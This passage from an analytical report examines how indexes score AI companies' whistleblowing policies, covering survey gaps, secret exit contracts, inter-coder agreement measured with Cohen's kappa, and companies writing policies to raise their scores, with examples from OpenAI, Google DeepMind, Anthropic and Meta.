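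A lack of public complaints is even harder to score, because the companies with the worst press are often those whose former staff feel free to talk. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowers, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. That could mean the staff are content, that they are afraid, or that foreign researchers don't know where to look.

More internal reports can be a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. Reporting may have helped managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may simply encourage reports and also break fewer laws. Either way, an index that deducted points for each complaint would tend to mark down the companies with fewer legal problems.

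Anonymous surveys can help to show whether staff who raise no concerns are content or afraid. The Institute's standard for good practice is that at least 70 per cent of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear, but no company in its index has published such a figure. AIWI interviewed AI company workers and found that many did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. One employee said that asking about the procedures "feels uncomfortable". People who answer a whistleblowing charity's questions are probably more worried than their colleagues, so these interviews can't be used to estimate how common such problems are among all staff.

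Contracts are hard to score because the most restrictive ones can forbid people to mention them. An index compiled in April 2024 would have missed OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public the following month. The Institute scores missing information as zero, which gives companies a reason to disclose but treats a good secret policy the same as no policy. It would be more honest to publish two scores for each company, one assuming the worst about everything undisclosed and the other assuming the best. The gap between them would show how much of the company's conduct outsiders cannot judge.

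Coders' assessments of public documents also differ. AIWI praised OpenAI's 2024 policy for offering anonymous reporting with two-way communication. The Institute scored the 2026 policy zero on this feature, although AIWI supported the Institute's research on whistleblowing policies. OpenAI may have removed the feature, or one group may have read the text more strictly.

The usual check is to have two people score everything separately and calculate *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how much they agree beyond chance:

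κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of scores on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agreed on 30 of the 40 scores above, and chance alone would produce 10 matches, kappa would be about 0.67, which would be respectable for judgements of this kind. Only one coder assigned the 40 scores, which is another reason to treat them as an illustration.

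### Policies written to score well

Once companies care about a score, they may improve only the documents it measures. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for reputation. As an example of weak follow-through, they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

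Scores for whistleblowing policies have risen quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025) gave OpenAI 3.56, Anthropic 2.44 and Google DeepMind 1.54. The ISO standard itself scored only 8.35. A year later, all three companies scored between 5.4 and 5.7. If the Institute used the same scoring method both times, Google's score more than tripled.

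Some of this is real progress. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reported that Anthropic had no public policy in November 2025, and the company has since published one. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take the index more seriously, and cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. But Google had still not published a policy for its staff by July 2026, so its higher score partly reflects better answers to a questionnaire.

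A company's policy score can differ sharply from its conduct. Meta got 4.7 out of 10, including full marks for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation, while it was enforcing the order that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams from criticising it. The Institute reported that Meta's conduct undermined its "reasonable" policy scores, a conflict that readers could not have seen from the 4.7 alone.

The best defence is to score things that are hard to fake. At Level 2, AIWI asks for the number of reports, what the company did about them, and how many of the people who reported have since left. An outside auditor could check these figures, but nobody can audit a promise not to retaliate until someone has tested it. All nine of the Institute's companies scored zero on a similar item, though some large companies in other industries, including Volkswagen and Siemens, are much more open about their whistleblowing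 systems.

The people who do the scoring can also face pressure. The Information reported that a company it did not name sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.
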